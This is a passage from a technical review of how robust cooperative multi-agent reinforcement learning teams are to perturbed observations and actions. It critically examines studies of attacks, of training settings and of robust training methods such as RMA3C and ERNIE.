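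They compromised one, two or three agents at random, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.06. The table shows the average safety cost per episode under MinMax-C, an attack designed to cause unsafe joint actions while accounting for how teammates are likely to compensate. The last column gives the cost under random noise within the same budget.

| Algorithm | No disturbance | 1 agent | 2 agents | 3 agents | 3 agents, random noise |
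|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 21.4 | 0.0 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 13.2 | 18.8 | 26.3 | 8.1 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 35.3 | 43.1 | 46.8 | 46.9 |
| MACPO | 66.1 | 106.5 | 126.4 | 129.8 | 128.8 |

If damage followed the one-step bound, the added cost would grow in the ratio 1:4:9. The measured ratio was 1:1.3:2.6 for MAPPO-Lag and 1:1.5:1.6 for MACPO. The other two algorithms gave 1:1.9:3.2 and 1:1.9:2.4, which is close to linear growth.

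These figures are consistent with the bound, which is an upper limit and not an estimate of typical growth. They can't show how close the teams came to it, because the calculated values use arbitrary settings for $L$ and $c$ and cover a single disturbed step, while the measured costs are summed over a whole episode. MACPO also trained with a discount of 0.96, which would lower the one-step values to about 3, 12 and 26.

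The costs vary so much that even the measured ratios are uncertain. MACPO's cost was 106.5 ± 34.8 with one compromised agent and 129.8 ± 41.5 with three. The increase was clearer for MAPPO-Lag, whose cost rose from 8.3 ± 4.3 to 21.4 ± 9.6.

When random noise affected three agents, it was almost as harmful as the attack for MACPO and HASAC-Lag but had little or no effect on the other two algorithms. Even without any disturbance, MACPO's finger was out of range on about 66 steps per episode. Perhaps MACPO's policy keeps the finger so close to the limit that almost any error pushes it past, whereas MAPPO-Lag's keeps it far enough away that only a well-aimed perturbation does.

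In several settings, the measured damage levelled off or fell as the perturbation budget increased. The true worst-case damage cannot fall, because a larger budget still allows every smaller perturbation. Where the measured damage fell, the attack must therefore have missed more harmful perturbations. The measurements are lower limits on the worst case.

In a second task, where six agents control a running robot, the safety cost rose with the number of compromised agents under all four algorithms. For MACPO and MAPPO-Lag, compromising more agents had a more visible effect than increasing the perturbation budget. The tighter one-step limit depends only on the product $m\epsilon$, so doubling either factor changes it by the same amount, but the measured costs did not follow that pattern.

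The damage can also depend on which agents are compromised, not just how many. Zhu and colleagues chose them at random, so a different set of three could do more damage. Li and colleagues, who study vulnerable agents in large teams, prove that finding the most harmful set is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can solve every case efficiently. Checking every possible set is feasible for a team of 10 but not for a team of 1,000.

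### Normal reward, worse safety

The attack on three MAPPO-Lag agents raised the safety cost from 0 to 21.4, but the average reward barely changed, from 618.7 to 626.6. MACPO's average reward was 526.3 without a disturbance and 537.6 with three agents under attack. Random noise on three MACPO agents caused about the same safety cost and lowered the reward to 497.4. All these differences in reward are smaller than the variation between episodes.

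The reward in this task depends on how well the hands turn the objects, while the safety cost depends on the position of one finger. A finger that moves too far may still help with the turning. Zhu and colleagues note that actions with a high reward can lie close to the safety limit, so a small error may push an action past it without making the team worse at its task.

Team return, the usual measure in robustness experiments, would not show this kind of damage. Zhu and colleagues recommend that operators compare the observed safety cost with the critic's prediction and treat a rising cost as a warning even when the reward looks normal.

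## Which algorithms and training choices make teams more or less sensitive

In Zhu and colleagues' robot-hand task, the same random noise harmed the MACPO team far more than the MAPPO-Lag team, so the learning algorithm can greatly affect how sensitive a team is to noise.

Li and colleagues compared training methods on a much larger scale in their *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained about 3,000 teams, one for each combination of 18 tasks, 34 training configurations and 5 random seeds, and tested each team under 27 conditions. They count each test as an experiment, for a total of 82,620.

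### Performance during a disturbance and after it

The tasks come from four simulated environments.

| Environment | Tasks | What the agents do | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hands | 6 | Push a block, stack blocks, or throw and catch an object with two hands | About 80 |
| Quadrotors | 6 | Fly small drones to their goals, sometimes among obstacles | About 1,600 |
| Traffic | 3 | Time the lights at 25 junctions, or adjust the speeds of vehicles in a column | About 1,000 |
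| Voltage control | 3 | Keep a power grid's voltage within limits, using 6, 22 or 38 solar installations | About 200 |

Li and colleagues call these environments "real-world" because they model existing robots or draw on real data. They left out the only traffic task based on an actual road network, Monaco's, because its agents differ in what they observe and do.

They trained teams with MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, then tested the teams under 13 disturbances. HAPPO is a relative of MAPPO that gives each agent its own network and updates the agents one after another. Six of the disturbances affect observations. These are Gaussian noise, a greedy attack and a learned attack, each applied once to all agents with a budget of 0.1 and once to a single agent with a budget of 0.2. Six more affect actions, again for all agents or one, and the last changes the environment, for example by adding obstacles.

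Each disturbance $u$ produces two scores. Robustness is the expected return while the disturbance continues. Resilience is the expected return after it ends, starting at time $t_u$ from the state $s_u$ in which it left the team:

$$J^{\text{robust}} = \mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t \;\Big|\; s_0,\ u \text{ present}\Big], \qquad J^{\text{resilience}} = \mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\sum_{t \ge t_u} \gamma^t r_t \;\Big|\; s_{t_u} = s_u,\ u \text{ absent}\Big].$$

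A team can be resilient without being robust. When a greedy attack disturbed the observations of two quadrotors, they flew to roughly the right places but kept drifting off their exact goals. Once the attack stopped, they reached the goals normally.

In another task, extra obstacles caused only minor collisions on the way to a shared goal. But when the quadrotors started again from where that test had left them, already near the goal, one accelerated too hard and overshot, and both then struggled to settle. This pair was robust but not resilient. (The paper's appendix swaps the two labels in its headings, but its description of the flights is clear.)

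Robustness here means a team's return under observation errors, not how much its return drops. By this measure, a team whose return falls from 100 to 80 is more robust than one whose return falls from 60 to 55, although it loses four times as much.

The measure also misses harm that the reward doesn't capture. *OmniPiano* (2026) describes simulated robot hands that play the piano, trained with Independent PPO (IPPO), a version of PPO in which each agent learns its own critic from its own observations. Under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the return stayed close to normal, but the F1 score fell from about 0.29 to 0.15. The F1 score combines the share of required notes that the hands played with the share of played notes that were correct.

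### Better teams under mild and severe disturbance

Configurations with a high undisturbed return, which Li and colleagues call cooperation, also tended to have high robustness and resilience, but the link weakened as disturbances became more damaging. To measure this, they took the correlation between cooperation and robustness or resilience under each disturbance, and compared it with how much that disturbance reduced performance. This gave $r = 0.85$ for robustness and $r = 0.76$ for resilience, both with $p < 0.001$. These values describe how steadily the link weakened, not how strong it was.

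Part of the pattern follows from defining robustness as the return under disturbance. As the disturbance shrinks to zero, that return approaches the undisturbed return, and the correlation between the two approaches 1. Almost any system would therefore show a strong correlation under mild disturbance and a weaker one as the disturbance grows. Configurations that failed to learn the task would also strengthen the correlation, because they score badly with or without noise.

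The practical advice still holds despite this objection. Someone who expects only small sensor errors cares about the return under those errors, and the team with the best normal return is probably a good choice. Normal return is a much less reliable guide to choosing a team when disturbances are severe.

### Noise on all agents and noise on one

Li and colleagues also tested whether a team that withstands one disturbance tends to withstand another. They correlated the robustness scores for each pair of disturbances, then tested whether the correlations depended on the type of disturbance (observation, action or environment) and on whether it affected one agent or all of them. The correlations depended on both type ($F(2,153) = 9.53$, $p < 0.001$) and number of agents ($F(1,142) = 4.36$, $p < 0.05$). They conclude that robustness does not carry over between types of disturbance, or between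 disturbances to one agent and disturbances to all of them.

The evidence on the number of agents is weak. The reported $F$ implies that the number of agents accounts for about 3% of the variation in the correlations, compared with 11% for the type of disturbance. The degrees of freedom also imply 144 correlations, which is 12 × 12, so the test seems to have counted each pair of disturbances twice and included each disturbance's correlation with itself. Counting each pair once would reduce $F$ to about 2, which is too small to be significant, while the difference between types would remain significant after the same correction.

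The test also mixes observation and action disturbances, and the budget changes along with the number of agents. Li and colleagues' recommendation to test both settings is still sensible. Noise on every agent shows how well each policy tolerates its own errors, whereas noise on one agent also shows how its teammates cope. But the study does not establish that results in one setting are uninformative about the other.

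### Which algorithm copes with which error

MAPPO, HAPPO and MADDPG did not differ significantly in overall robustness or resilience. MAPPO and HAPPO did better when observations were wrong, while MADDPG did better when actions were wrong.

Li and colleagues attribute the advantage of MAPPO and HAPPO to their centralised critics, which they say make learning more efficient and policies more robust to noisy observations. But MADDPG also has a centralised critic, as *Learning to Lead Themselves* (2025) notes, so that can't explain their advantage over it. A centralised critic also doesn't always help, since IPPO, which doesn't have one, beat MAPPO in three scenarios without any disturbance in the battle simulator *TABX* (2026).

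Their explanation for MADDPG is more convincing. MADDPG adds random noise to its actions throughout training, so its agents get used to imprecise actions, whereas the policies of MAPPO and HAPPO become nearly deterministic. If this explanation is right, MADDPG teams trained with more noise should withstand disturbed actions better. Li and colleagues trained MADDPG at five noise levels, from 0.001 to 1, but report only that the overall effect of more noise depended on the task.

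*Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* found a similar split in StarCraft, where MAPPO coped better than QMIX with disturbed observations, while QMIX sometimes still won with disturbed actions. The agents' own networks had the same structure, so the split may come from the central network used in training, which is a mixing network in QMIX and a critic in MAPPO. The two methods also differ in how they learn and choose actions, which could also explain the split.

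### Training choices, alone and in combination

In 9 of the 18 tasks, the training settings affected performance more than the choice of algorithm did. Li and colleagues first changed one setting at a time from its default. They then found the best combination for each task and used a regression to estimate how much of each setting's individual gain carried over to that combination, with a weight of 1 meaning all of it and 0 meaning none.

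| Change | What it means | Effect on its own | Test statistic | Weight for robustness in combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster critic | The critic learns in larger steps than the actors | Better | $t = 10.02$ | 0.42 |
| GAE off | Generalised Advantage Estimation (GAE) blends short- and long-term estimates of how much better than expected an action was | Better | $t = 7.44$ | −0.18 (not significant) |
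| Parameter sharing on | All agents use one network | Worse | $t = 7.01$ | 0.90 |
| More exploration | MAPPO and HAPPO earn a larger bonus for varied actions | Better | $t = 6.64$ | 1.23 |
| Leaky ReLU | Each artificial neuron passes on a small part of a negative input, where the usual ReLU passes on nothing | Better | $t = 6.31$ | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Early stopping | The team keeps its best saved version instead of its last | Better | $t = 6.16$ | Not in the regression |
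| PopArt off | PopArt rescales the critic's targets as the size of returns changes | Better | $t = 4.84$ | 1.66 |

All seven individual effects have $p < 0.001$, but these tests do not isolate robustness. Most appear to use 162 comparisons, which matches 18 tasks, three algorithms and three scores (cooperation, robustness and resilience). A setting could therefore reach significance mainly by improving normal performance. The three scores for one team also tend to be correlated, so the tests overstate the independent evidence. The parameter-sharing test also has 162 comparisons, although HAPPO can't share parameters, so it should not have contributed any.

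A faster critic, more exploration and leaving out PopArt still helped when settings were combined, but Leaky ReLU and switching off GAE did not, although Li and colleagues recommend both. The regression covers only the best-performing combination in each task, so it is not strong evidence against these two settings, but it makes the evidence for them less consistent.

The explanations for these effects are mostly untested. The effect of a faster critic fits an established theory of actor-critic learning, which says the critic should be nearly accurate before the actors update. To explain the effect of Leaky ReLU, Li and colleagues argue that neurons that never fire in training can become active when an observation is wrong and pass errors to the rest of the network. They did not report measuring whether this happened.

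Rewards in a robot-hand task varied much less predictably over an episode than rewards in a standard benchmark of simulated walking robots. This supports the view that generalized advantage estimation (GAE) does badly when future rewards are hard to predict.

With MAPPO on that benchmark, switching off GAE lowered the return without disturbances by 33% for a four-legged robot and 66% for a running robot. Switching off PopArt lowered it by 29% and 54%. Neither change had much effect in two StarCraft battles, so whether the advice to switch these techniques off is sound depends heavily on the task.

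### One network for the whole team

Parameter sharing made teams worse on average, but it had a positive weight in the best combinations. Li and colleagues attribute the positive weight to the traffic tasks, where the agents are alike and can benefit from the same policy. Without disturbance, StarCraft teams also did better with a shared network. In a battle with three Marines, giving each unit its own network lowered the return from 18.6 to 11.6. On the simulated robots, whose joints do different jobs, separate networks raised the return by more than 40%.

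*Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows how a shared network can make a team sensitive to noise. Two robots, one heavy and one light, move along a line. They share a reward for the highest speed either of them reaches, minus the energy they use, so the light robot should move and the heavy one should stay still. With separate networks, each robot learns its role and can ignore its observations.

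When a light robot and a heavy robot share a network and start from rest, the network must give both the same action. The same push makes the light robot go faster, and the network can then tell the two apart by their speeds. Random observation errors of up to 0.3 sometimes made the heavy robot appear to be the faster one, and it started moving. Robots with separate networks behaved the same with and without these errors.

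Sharing a network hurt performance more in a corridor too narrow for two robots to pass, where one had to give way. Robots with a shared network had to work out from their positions and speeds which of them should wait, and even slight noise stopped them from completing the task. Robots with separate networks still succeeded about 20% of the time at high noise levels.

Separate networks still outperformed shared ones after training with noise. In one task, two robots had to carry an unevenly weighted load through a gap, with errors of up to 0.2 in their observations during training. Separate networks succeeded more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 40% for shared ones.

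All these tasks require the robots to play different roles, and the shared network had no label identifying which robot it was controlling. Adding a label is a common fix, though *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning* warns that it can make the policy change abruptly from one role to another. The results from these tasks would not apply directly to eight Marines that all do the same job.

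Li and colleagues suggest that a shared policy is also more vulnerable when disturbances affect the other agents. In an extreme example from *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), four agents navigated an 8-by-8 grid using one PPO network, and a small attack on their observations reduced their success rate to 2.5%. The paper did not compare shared and separate networks, so sharing may not have been the cause.

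### Keeping the best version

A team's robustness can keep changing after its normal return levels off. At regular intervals during training, Li and colleagues added up each team's scores for cooperation, robustness and resilience, and kept the version with the highest total. This raised cooperation by 2.85%, robustness by 13.62% and resilience by 2.48% compared with keeping the final version.

These gains are probably too high, because Li and colleagues chose a version using the same kind of score they then report. If ten versions were equally robust and each measurement had some random error, the best score would be too high by an average of 1.54 standard deviations of that error.

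The chosen version can't score lower than the final one, which Li and colleagues present as an advantage. This also guarantees a combined gain of at least zero, so a significant gain is weak evidence that the method works. A fairer test would choose the version using some disturbances and report its performance under others.

### What tuning alone achieved

With the best combination of settings for each task, Li and colleagues improved cooperation by an average of 52.60%, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34%, without any special training for robustness.

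Despite the gain in robustness, disturbances may lower the teams' performance by more than before. Suppose a default team earns 100 points more than an untrained team in normal conditions and 80 points more under disturbance. Applying the two average gains would raise these figures to 152.6 and 107.8. The loss caused by the disturbance would then grow from 20 points to 44.8, and the share of its performance that the team kept would fall from 80% to 71%. The averages over 18 tasks are compatible with this outcome but don't show how often it happened.

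The averages also combine very different tasks. Li and colleagues divide each improvement by the default team's advantage over an untrained team. When that advantage is tiny, a modest improvement produces a very large percentage, and in the most sensitive task a single setting could change robustness by 1,123%. They limited the influence of extreme values and weighted every task equally, but the average gain of 34.78% is still a poor guide to what to expect from a new task. They also chose the best settings using the same scores they reported, which again tends to inflate the results.

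A test of ERNIE, a method that trains policies to react less to small changes in their observations, provides better evidence. Li and colleagues trained new teams with ERNIE, using the settings that had worked best for ordinary teams. These teams scored 89.43% higher on cooperation, 65.83% higher on robustness and 82.96% higher on resilience than teams trained with ERNIE's default settings. Because the settings were chosen from other teams' results, lucky scores in that selection can't explain all of the improvement, although the tasks were the same.

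Experiments on robust training therefore need well-tuned baselines. If a new method improves robustness by a third over an untuned MAPPO team, ordinary tuning of MAPPO might have produced the same gain.

### Whether coordination makes a team fragile

Li and colleagues found that configurations with higher normal return also did better under mild disturbances. This contradicts a strong version of Lin and colleagues' hypothesis, in which better coordination always makes teams more fragile. Under severe disturbances the link weakened but did not become a trade-off. Normal performance and robustness can still conflict, since in one case Li and colleagues show, changing the settings raised the first and lowered the second.

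Work on value decomposition is also evidence against a general trade-off. Li and colleagues left these methods out because most of their tasks need continuous actions. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) modified value-decomposition methods to prepare teams for changed conditions, and found that this did not necessarily reduce performance in the original environment. In a StarCraft battle with strong noise in the enemies' positions, modified teams that had prepared for small changes did better than the originals, but preparing for large changes made teams too cautious.

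This evidence doesn't settle whether dependence between agents increases the damage from an error. Li and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean the undisturbed return, which a quadrotor team can raise by flying more steadily without coordinating any better. A high return also raises their robustness score, even when the loss is large.

A direct test would compare equally skilled teams whose members depend on one another to different degrees, and measure how much return each team loses. The food-collecting experiment by Andam and colleagues comes closer, because the same attack did far more damage when the rules required every agent to take part. The task determined how much the agents needed one another, and no choice of algorithm or training settings could have removed that requirement.

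## Training teams to withstand disturbed observations

Ordinary training never shows agents false observations. Robust training either exposes them to false observations or penalises policies that would react strongly to one. The designer first has to choose an objective, because there may be no team that does best in every situation, whatever the disturbance.

### What a robust team can aim for

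Zhang and colleagues' 2020 model of false observations for a single agent is called the state-adversarial Markov decision process. Han and colleagues extended it to teams as the state-adversarial Markov game. Each agent has its own adversary, which observes the true state $s$ and shows the agent some allowed state. The agent chooses its action from that state alone, without memory, while the rewards and the next state depend on the true state. The worst-case value of a joint policy $\pi$ is its expected return from $s$ when the adversaries' joint policy $\chi$ does the most harm:

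$$\bar V_{\pi}(s) = \min_{\chi} V_{\pi,\chi}(s) .$$

An optimal policy would have the highest worst-case value from every state. Han and colleagues use a small game to show that such a policy may not exist. Two agents each choose action A or B. The team earns 1 point when they choose the same action in the "match" state or different actions in the "differ" state. The team moves to the other state whenever the agents choose the same action, and otherwise stays where it is. With a discount factor of 0.99, earning a point at every step gives a total value of 100. The adversaries can show either agent either state.

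| Joint policy | Worst-case value from "match" | Worst-case value from "differ" |
|---|---|---|
| Do what the observed state requires | 0 | 0 |
| Choose at random | 50 | 50 |
| Always choose the same action | 50.25 | 49.75 |
| Always choose different actions | 0 | 100 |

To guarantee 100 from the "differ" state, the agents must choose different actions whatever they observe, even when the adversaries show both of them "match". But then they also choose different actions when the state really is "match" and earn nothing, so no policy is best from both states.

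A robust Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no single agent or adversary can gain by changing its own policy, whatever the state. Han and colleagues argue that such an equilibrium is not guaranteed to exist either. They change the game so that choosing the same action in the "match" state keeps the team in that state, and claim that an equilibrium would require the agents to always choose the same action in one state and always choose different actions in the other.

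This example doesn't prove the point, because random choice is an equilibrium. If both agents choose at random, neither can change the chance of a match by itself, and nor can the adversaries.

A simpler game shows that the conclusion is still right. Suppose the state never changes, and each agent earns the team half a point by pressing the left button in the first state or the right button in the second. An equilibrium would require each agent to press left whatever it observes, to score in the first state, and also to press right whatever it observes, to score in the second, which is impossible.

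Han and colleagues therefore propose a weaker aim, which is to maximise the worst-case value averaged over the possible starting states $s_0$:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[\bar V_{\pi}(s_0)\big] .$$

They prove that some policy achieves this maximum whenever the numbers of states and actions are finite. If their first game always starts in "differ", the best policy is to always choose different actions. If both starting states are equally likely, no policy can guarantee more than 50, because the adversaries can always show the same state, which gives the agents no information.

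Robustness can reduce a team's reward when observations are accurate. In the same game, with equally likely starts, every policy that guarantees 50 earns only 50 when all observations are accurate, while a team that trusts its observations earns 100.

### Training agents and adversaries together

Han and colleagues' algorithm, Robust Multi-Agent Adversarial Actor-Critic (RMA3C), searches for a policy with the best average worst-case value. It adds an adversary network for each agent to an actor-critic method with a central critic. At each step, the adversaries perturb the states within the budget, and the actors respond to the perturbed states. The algorithm then updates the actors to raise the critic's estimate and the adversaries to lower it. These opposing updates may never converge, so RMA3C may not find a best policy even though one provably exists.

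RMA3C trains agents against adversaries that try to reduce the team's return, so it can reduce harm at all three stages. The agents can learn to change their actions less often when their observations are disturbed, to prefer actions that do little damage when wrong, or to make up for a teammate's error.

Han and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated agents moving in two dimensions. In the task below, three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding. M3DDPG is a version of MADDPG that prepares each agent for harmful actions by the others. The figures are average rewards per episode, and values closer to zero are better.

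| Algorithm | Accurate observations | Random noise | Trained adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | −389 | −488 | −538 |
| M3DDPG | −391 | −479 | −516 |
| MAPPO | −382 | −524 | −572 |
| RMA3C | – | −390 | −401 |

Under random noise, RMA3C did about as well as MADDPG did with accurate observations. The comparison doesn't include RMA3C with accurate observations, so it's unclear how much performance RMA3C lost by being trained for robustness. In a second task, where two agents had to guide each other to their targets, RMA3C scored −46 under noise, while MAPPO scored −38 with accurate observations.

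The trained adversaries came from RMA3C's own training, so its agents had practised against them. A new adversary trained against the finished agents might push their reward well below −401. The perturbations were also large, changing each number in an observation by up to 1.0. This is ten times the limit Zhou and Liu used in StarCraft, although the two environments scale their features differently.

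RMA3C's advantage shrank in a larger team. With six agents and trained adversaries, it scored −3,079, which was 1.4% better than MAPPO's −3,122. MADDPG scored −3,405.

### Penalising large reactions to small changes

ERNIE doesn't train an adversary network to plan over whole episodes. It looks for the most disruptive perturbation of one observation at a time. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, add a penalty to the loss of an existing algorithm such as MAPPO or MADDPG. For agent $k$ with observation $o_k$ and policy $\pi_{\theta_k}$, the penalty is

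$$R(o_k; \theta_k) = \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} D\big(\pi_{\theta_k}(o_k + \delta),\, \pi_{\theta_k}(o_k)\big) .$$

Here $D$ measures how much the policy's output changes. For a policy that outputs probabilities, $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a policy with a single output, $D$ is the distance between the two outputs.

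Suppose a Stalker attacks the left Zealot with probability 0.9. ERNIE starts from a small perturbation of the Stalker's observation and takes a few gradient steps toward the perturbation that changes this probability most. If the probability falls to 0.3, the penalty is large, and the next update makes the two outputs more alike. A weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalties count relative to the ordinary loss.

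If a policy has Lipschitz constant $L_\pi$, an observation error of size at most $\epsilon$ can change its output by at most $L_\pi \epsilon$. ERNIE makes the policy less sensitive to errors around the observations that occur in training, but does not limit its sensitivity elsewhere.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that a smooth policy loses little return when its observations are slightly wrong:

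$$\big|V^{\pi}(s) - V^{\tilde\pi}(s)\big| \le \frac{2 L_\pi \epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2} .$$

$V^{\tilde\pi}$ is the expected return when a perturbation of at most $\epsilon$ changes the input at every step. $L_\pi$ limits the summed changes in all the action probabilities. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and a policy without memory, but it doesn't require the environment to be smooth.

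The proof adds the bounds on two losses. Wrong actions cause a loss of at most $L_\pi\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ over the episode. They also lead the agents to different states, which causes a further loss of at most $\gamma L_\pi\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. The two bounds add up to $L_\pi\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, so the factor of 2 in the theorem is unnecessary.

Bukharin and colleagues apply the theorem to a team by treating all the agents as one large agent. The Lipschitz constant then belongs to the joint policy and can be as large as the sum of the agents' own constants. With five agents and a discount of 0.99, the return can differ by at most 200. Even the tighter version of the bound guarantees a loss of no more than 20 only if each agent shifts at most 0.02% of its action probability at any step. The theorem explains why smoothness helps, but its bound is too loose to guarantee much for a team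 that has to switch targets.

#### Stabilising the training

Training with this penalty can be unstable. The usual method finds a perturbation, treats it as fixed and updates the policy against it. The updated policy then has a different worst perturbation, and a small change in the perturbation can cause a large change in the next update.

Bukharin and colleagues reduce this problem with a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and anticipates the follower's response. The policy is the leader and the perturbation is the follower. ERNIE computes the perturbation by a fixed number of gradient steps, so it can compute how the perturbation would change if the policy changed. It includes that effect in the policy's update, which requires two extra backward passes through the network. In two traffic tests, ERNIE did better with this method than without it.

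#### Results with ERNIE

Bukharin and colleagues trained four agents with accurate observations to control the traffic lights at four junctions, then tested them with observation noise, different car speeds, different traffic flows and changed road networks. ERNIE kept the reward steadier than the ordinary algorithm under these changes. Training with Gaussian noise helped against Gaussian noise but not when the cars' speed changed.

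Across ten training runs, the best teams performed equally well with and without ERNIE, but ERNIE greatly improved the worst ones. On four tasks with simulated moving agents, it did at least as well as MADDPG at every noise level. Wider networks performed better than narrow ones under large changes, but similarly under slight ones. These results date from 2023, and Li and colleagues later found that ERNIE's performance depends heavily on tuning.

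ERNIE's main penalty addresses only the first stage, in which a false observation changes an action. An extension, ERNIE-A, addresses the second by penalising the critic when its estimate of the team's return changes sharply because one agent has acted differently. In traffic tests where an adversary changed a random agent's action 3% or 5% of the time, teams trained with ERNIE-A kept a higher reward than ordinary teams. But the penalty smooths only the estimate, so a joint task can still fail when one agent errs. If the estimate becomes too smooth, it may hide errors that do serious harm to the team's return.

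### Adversarial training for path finding

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* combines several of these ideas in a more recent method and tests it on the grid task mentioned earlier. Four agents share one PPO network and have 64 steps to reach their goals. Each agent observes a 5-by-5 window whose entries are 0 or 1, marking obstacles, other agents and the direction of the agent's own goal.

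The first training recipe, Adv-PPO, makes four changes to ordinary PPO:

- It replaces about 30% of the observations in each update with perturbed ones. The attack uses a fixed copy of the original network, because an attack that changed along with the policy quickly made the policy almost deterministic.
- It adds a penalty on the largest change in action probabilities within a small budget. This penalty comes from the single-agent work of Zhang and colleagues and closely resembles ERNIE's. It starts only after the agents have begun to learn the task.
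- It adds a similar penalty for small random perturbations, which are cheaper to compute.
- It keeps the version of the network that does best under attack, instead of the one with the best normal performance.

The second recipe, Adv-PPO+MACER, continues training from an Adv-PPO network. It adds Gaussian noise to several copies of an observation and counts how often the network chooses each action across the copies. If the usual action doesn't win by a large enough margin, training penalizes the network.

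The table shows the percentage of agents that reached their goals. The average and the worst result cover 21 attack and noise settings. The last column shows the lowest success rate from a separate test that repeated a multi-step gradient attack from five random starting points.

| Training | Accurate observations | Average under attack | Worst setting | Repeated attack, budget 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
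| PPO | 95.8 | 73.3 | 2.5 | 72.5 |
| Adv-PPO | 96.7 | 92.4 | 59.2 | 79.2 |
| Adv-PPO+MACER | 95.0 | 94.8 | 77.5 | 82.5 |

The improvement in the worst setting is large, but it depends on the attack. A single-step gradient attack with a budget of 0.20 reduced PPO's success to 2.5%, while a multi-step attack with the same budget left it at 72.5%. The multi-step attack could have used the single-step perturbation, so it missed some of the most harmful choices. It may have missed harmful choices against the robust teams too, so their success rates are upper limits on their worst-case success.

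Under the repeated attack with a budget of 0.30, PPO succeeded 42.5% of the time, Adv-PPO 68.3% and Adv-PPO+MACER 75.8%. The ranking stayed the same, but the gap between the best and worst methods was 33 points rather than 75.

The perturbations are also easy to remove in this task because every true entry is 0 or 1. A perturbation of 0.20 turns a wall from 1 into 0.8, and rounding each entry to the nearest whole number would restore the true observation. The recipe omits this filter because it is meant to make the policy itself robust. A real detector that reports a wall in the wrong cell would change an entry by 1, which is closer to the random flips also included in the 21 settings.

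Like ERNIE, both recipes mainly address the first stage. The agents gather experience with accurate observations, and the algorithm perturbs those observations only when it updates the network, so during training no agent has to deal with a teammate that has acted on a false reading. Choosing the final network by its success under attack accounts for the effects on the team only indirectly.

### Preparing the teammates

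*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* instead trains the other agents to cope when one acts wrongly. It addresses the stages in which a wrong action harms the team and the harm spreads. In its model, an adversary may control one agent's actions for a whole episode, and the teammates don't know which agent. Each agent estimates how likely each teammate is to be compromised and updates these estimates from its history of observations and actions.

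The agents can then cooperate with teammates that behave normally and protect themselves from one that doesn't. Earlier methods train agents to be equally wary of all teammates, which can make them too cautious. The paper proves that, once enough time has passed to identify the compromised agent, adapting to it does at least as well as staying equally wary of everyone.

The paper also reports better resilience to attacks on observations. However, an agent with a faulty sensor may act normally most of the time, which makes it harder to identify than the adversary the paper models. The approach also helps little if every agent's observations are slightly wrong, because no agent can then reliably judge the others.

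### Whether smoother policies coordinate worse

To focus fire, two Stalkers should both switch targets as soon as the other Zealot becomes the weaker one. A policy that changes only gradually with its observations may not make this switch sharply enough.

Bukharin and colleagues reply with a second theorem, which states that some smooth policy earns nearly the best possible return if small changes in the state cause only small changes in the rewards and transitions. They construct this policy by applying softmax to the actions' scores, so that actions with similar scores get similar probabilities. The result applies to teams only if the team can draw one joint action for everybody, although they say it carries over unchanged.

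Suppose two agents score equally well if both attack left or both attack right, and much worse if they split. Sampling from a softmax over joint actions almost always gives one of the two good options. If the agents instead sample their actions independently, and each attacks left half of the time, they split half of the time.

The earlier example of two Stalkers with noisy health readings shows how this matters. A sharp policy always attacks the Zealot that looks weaker. A smooth policy can do the same after adding a private random number to the difference between the two readings. If that number has the same spread as the sensor error in the difference, the Stalkers split this often:

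| Policy | Accurate readings | Noisy readings |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0% | 22% |
| Smooth | 22% | 33% |

Noise raises the smooth policy's split rate by 11 percentage points instead of 22, so the policy is more robust by that measure, but it splits more often both with and without noise. A smaller reaction to noise is no benefit if it comes from the team acting randomly all the time.

A smooth policy can also be deterministic. Two Stalkers that always attack the left Zealot first have a perfectly smooth policy and never split their attacks. When the left Zealot is the healthier one, attacking it together still hurts them much less than splitting would. A fixed convention therefore works well when agreeing on a target matters more than picking the best one. The team that always chooses different actions in Han and colleagues' game relies on the same kind of convention.

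Whether robustness must reduce performance depends on which states a disturbance can make indistinguishable. If two such states need different joint actions, no policy can choose correctly in both without further information. If the disturbances are too small to confuse states that need different actions, a policy can stay constant in a region around each true observation and change only between those regions, so robustness need not reduce performance.

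The path-finding results belong to this easier case. Different observations differ by 1 in at least one entry, so perturbations of 0.20 or 0.30 can't make one look exactly like another. It is therefore unsurprising that success with accurate observations hardly changed, from 95.8% with PPO to 96.7% and 95.0% with the two recipes. Each setting covered 30 episodes with four agents, so one agent's outcome changes the success rate by 0.8 percentage points, and the test could easily miss a loss of a few points.

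Training for smoothness can still reduce success in that task. When the researcher trained a separate network to imitate a robust policy and maximise its stability under noise, success with accurate observations fell to 57.5%. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* attributes this drop to the imitating network reaching states that its training examples did not cover. If so, the failure came from how the network learned to be smooth rather than from smoothness itself.

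Health readings are a harder test than grid cells because they vary continuously. Even a small error can reverse the order of two Zealots with similar health, so a team that has to follow the true order can't be fully robust. Bukharin and colleagues suggest varying the weight of the smoothness penalty with the state. That could preserve sharp decisions where they matter, but only if the algorithm can recognise those states from observations that may be wrong.

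## Certificates that an agent's action will not change

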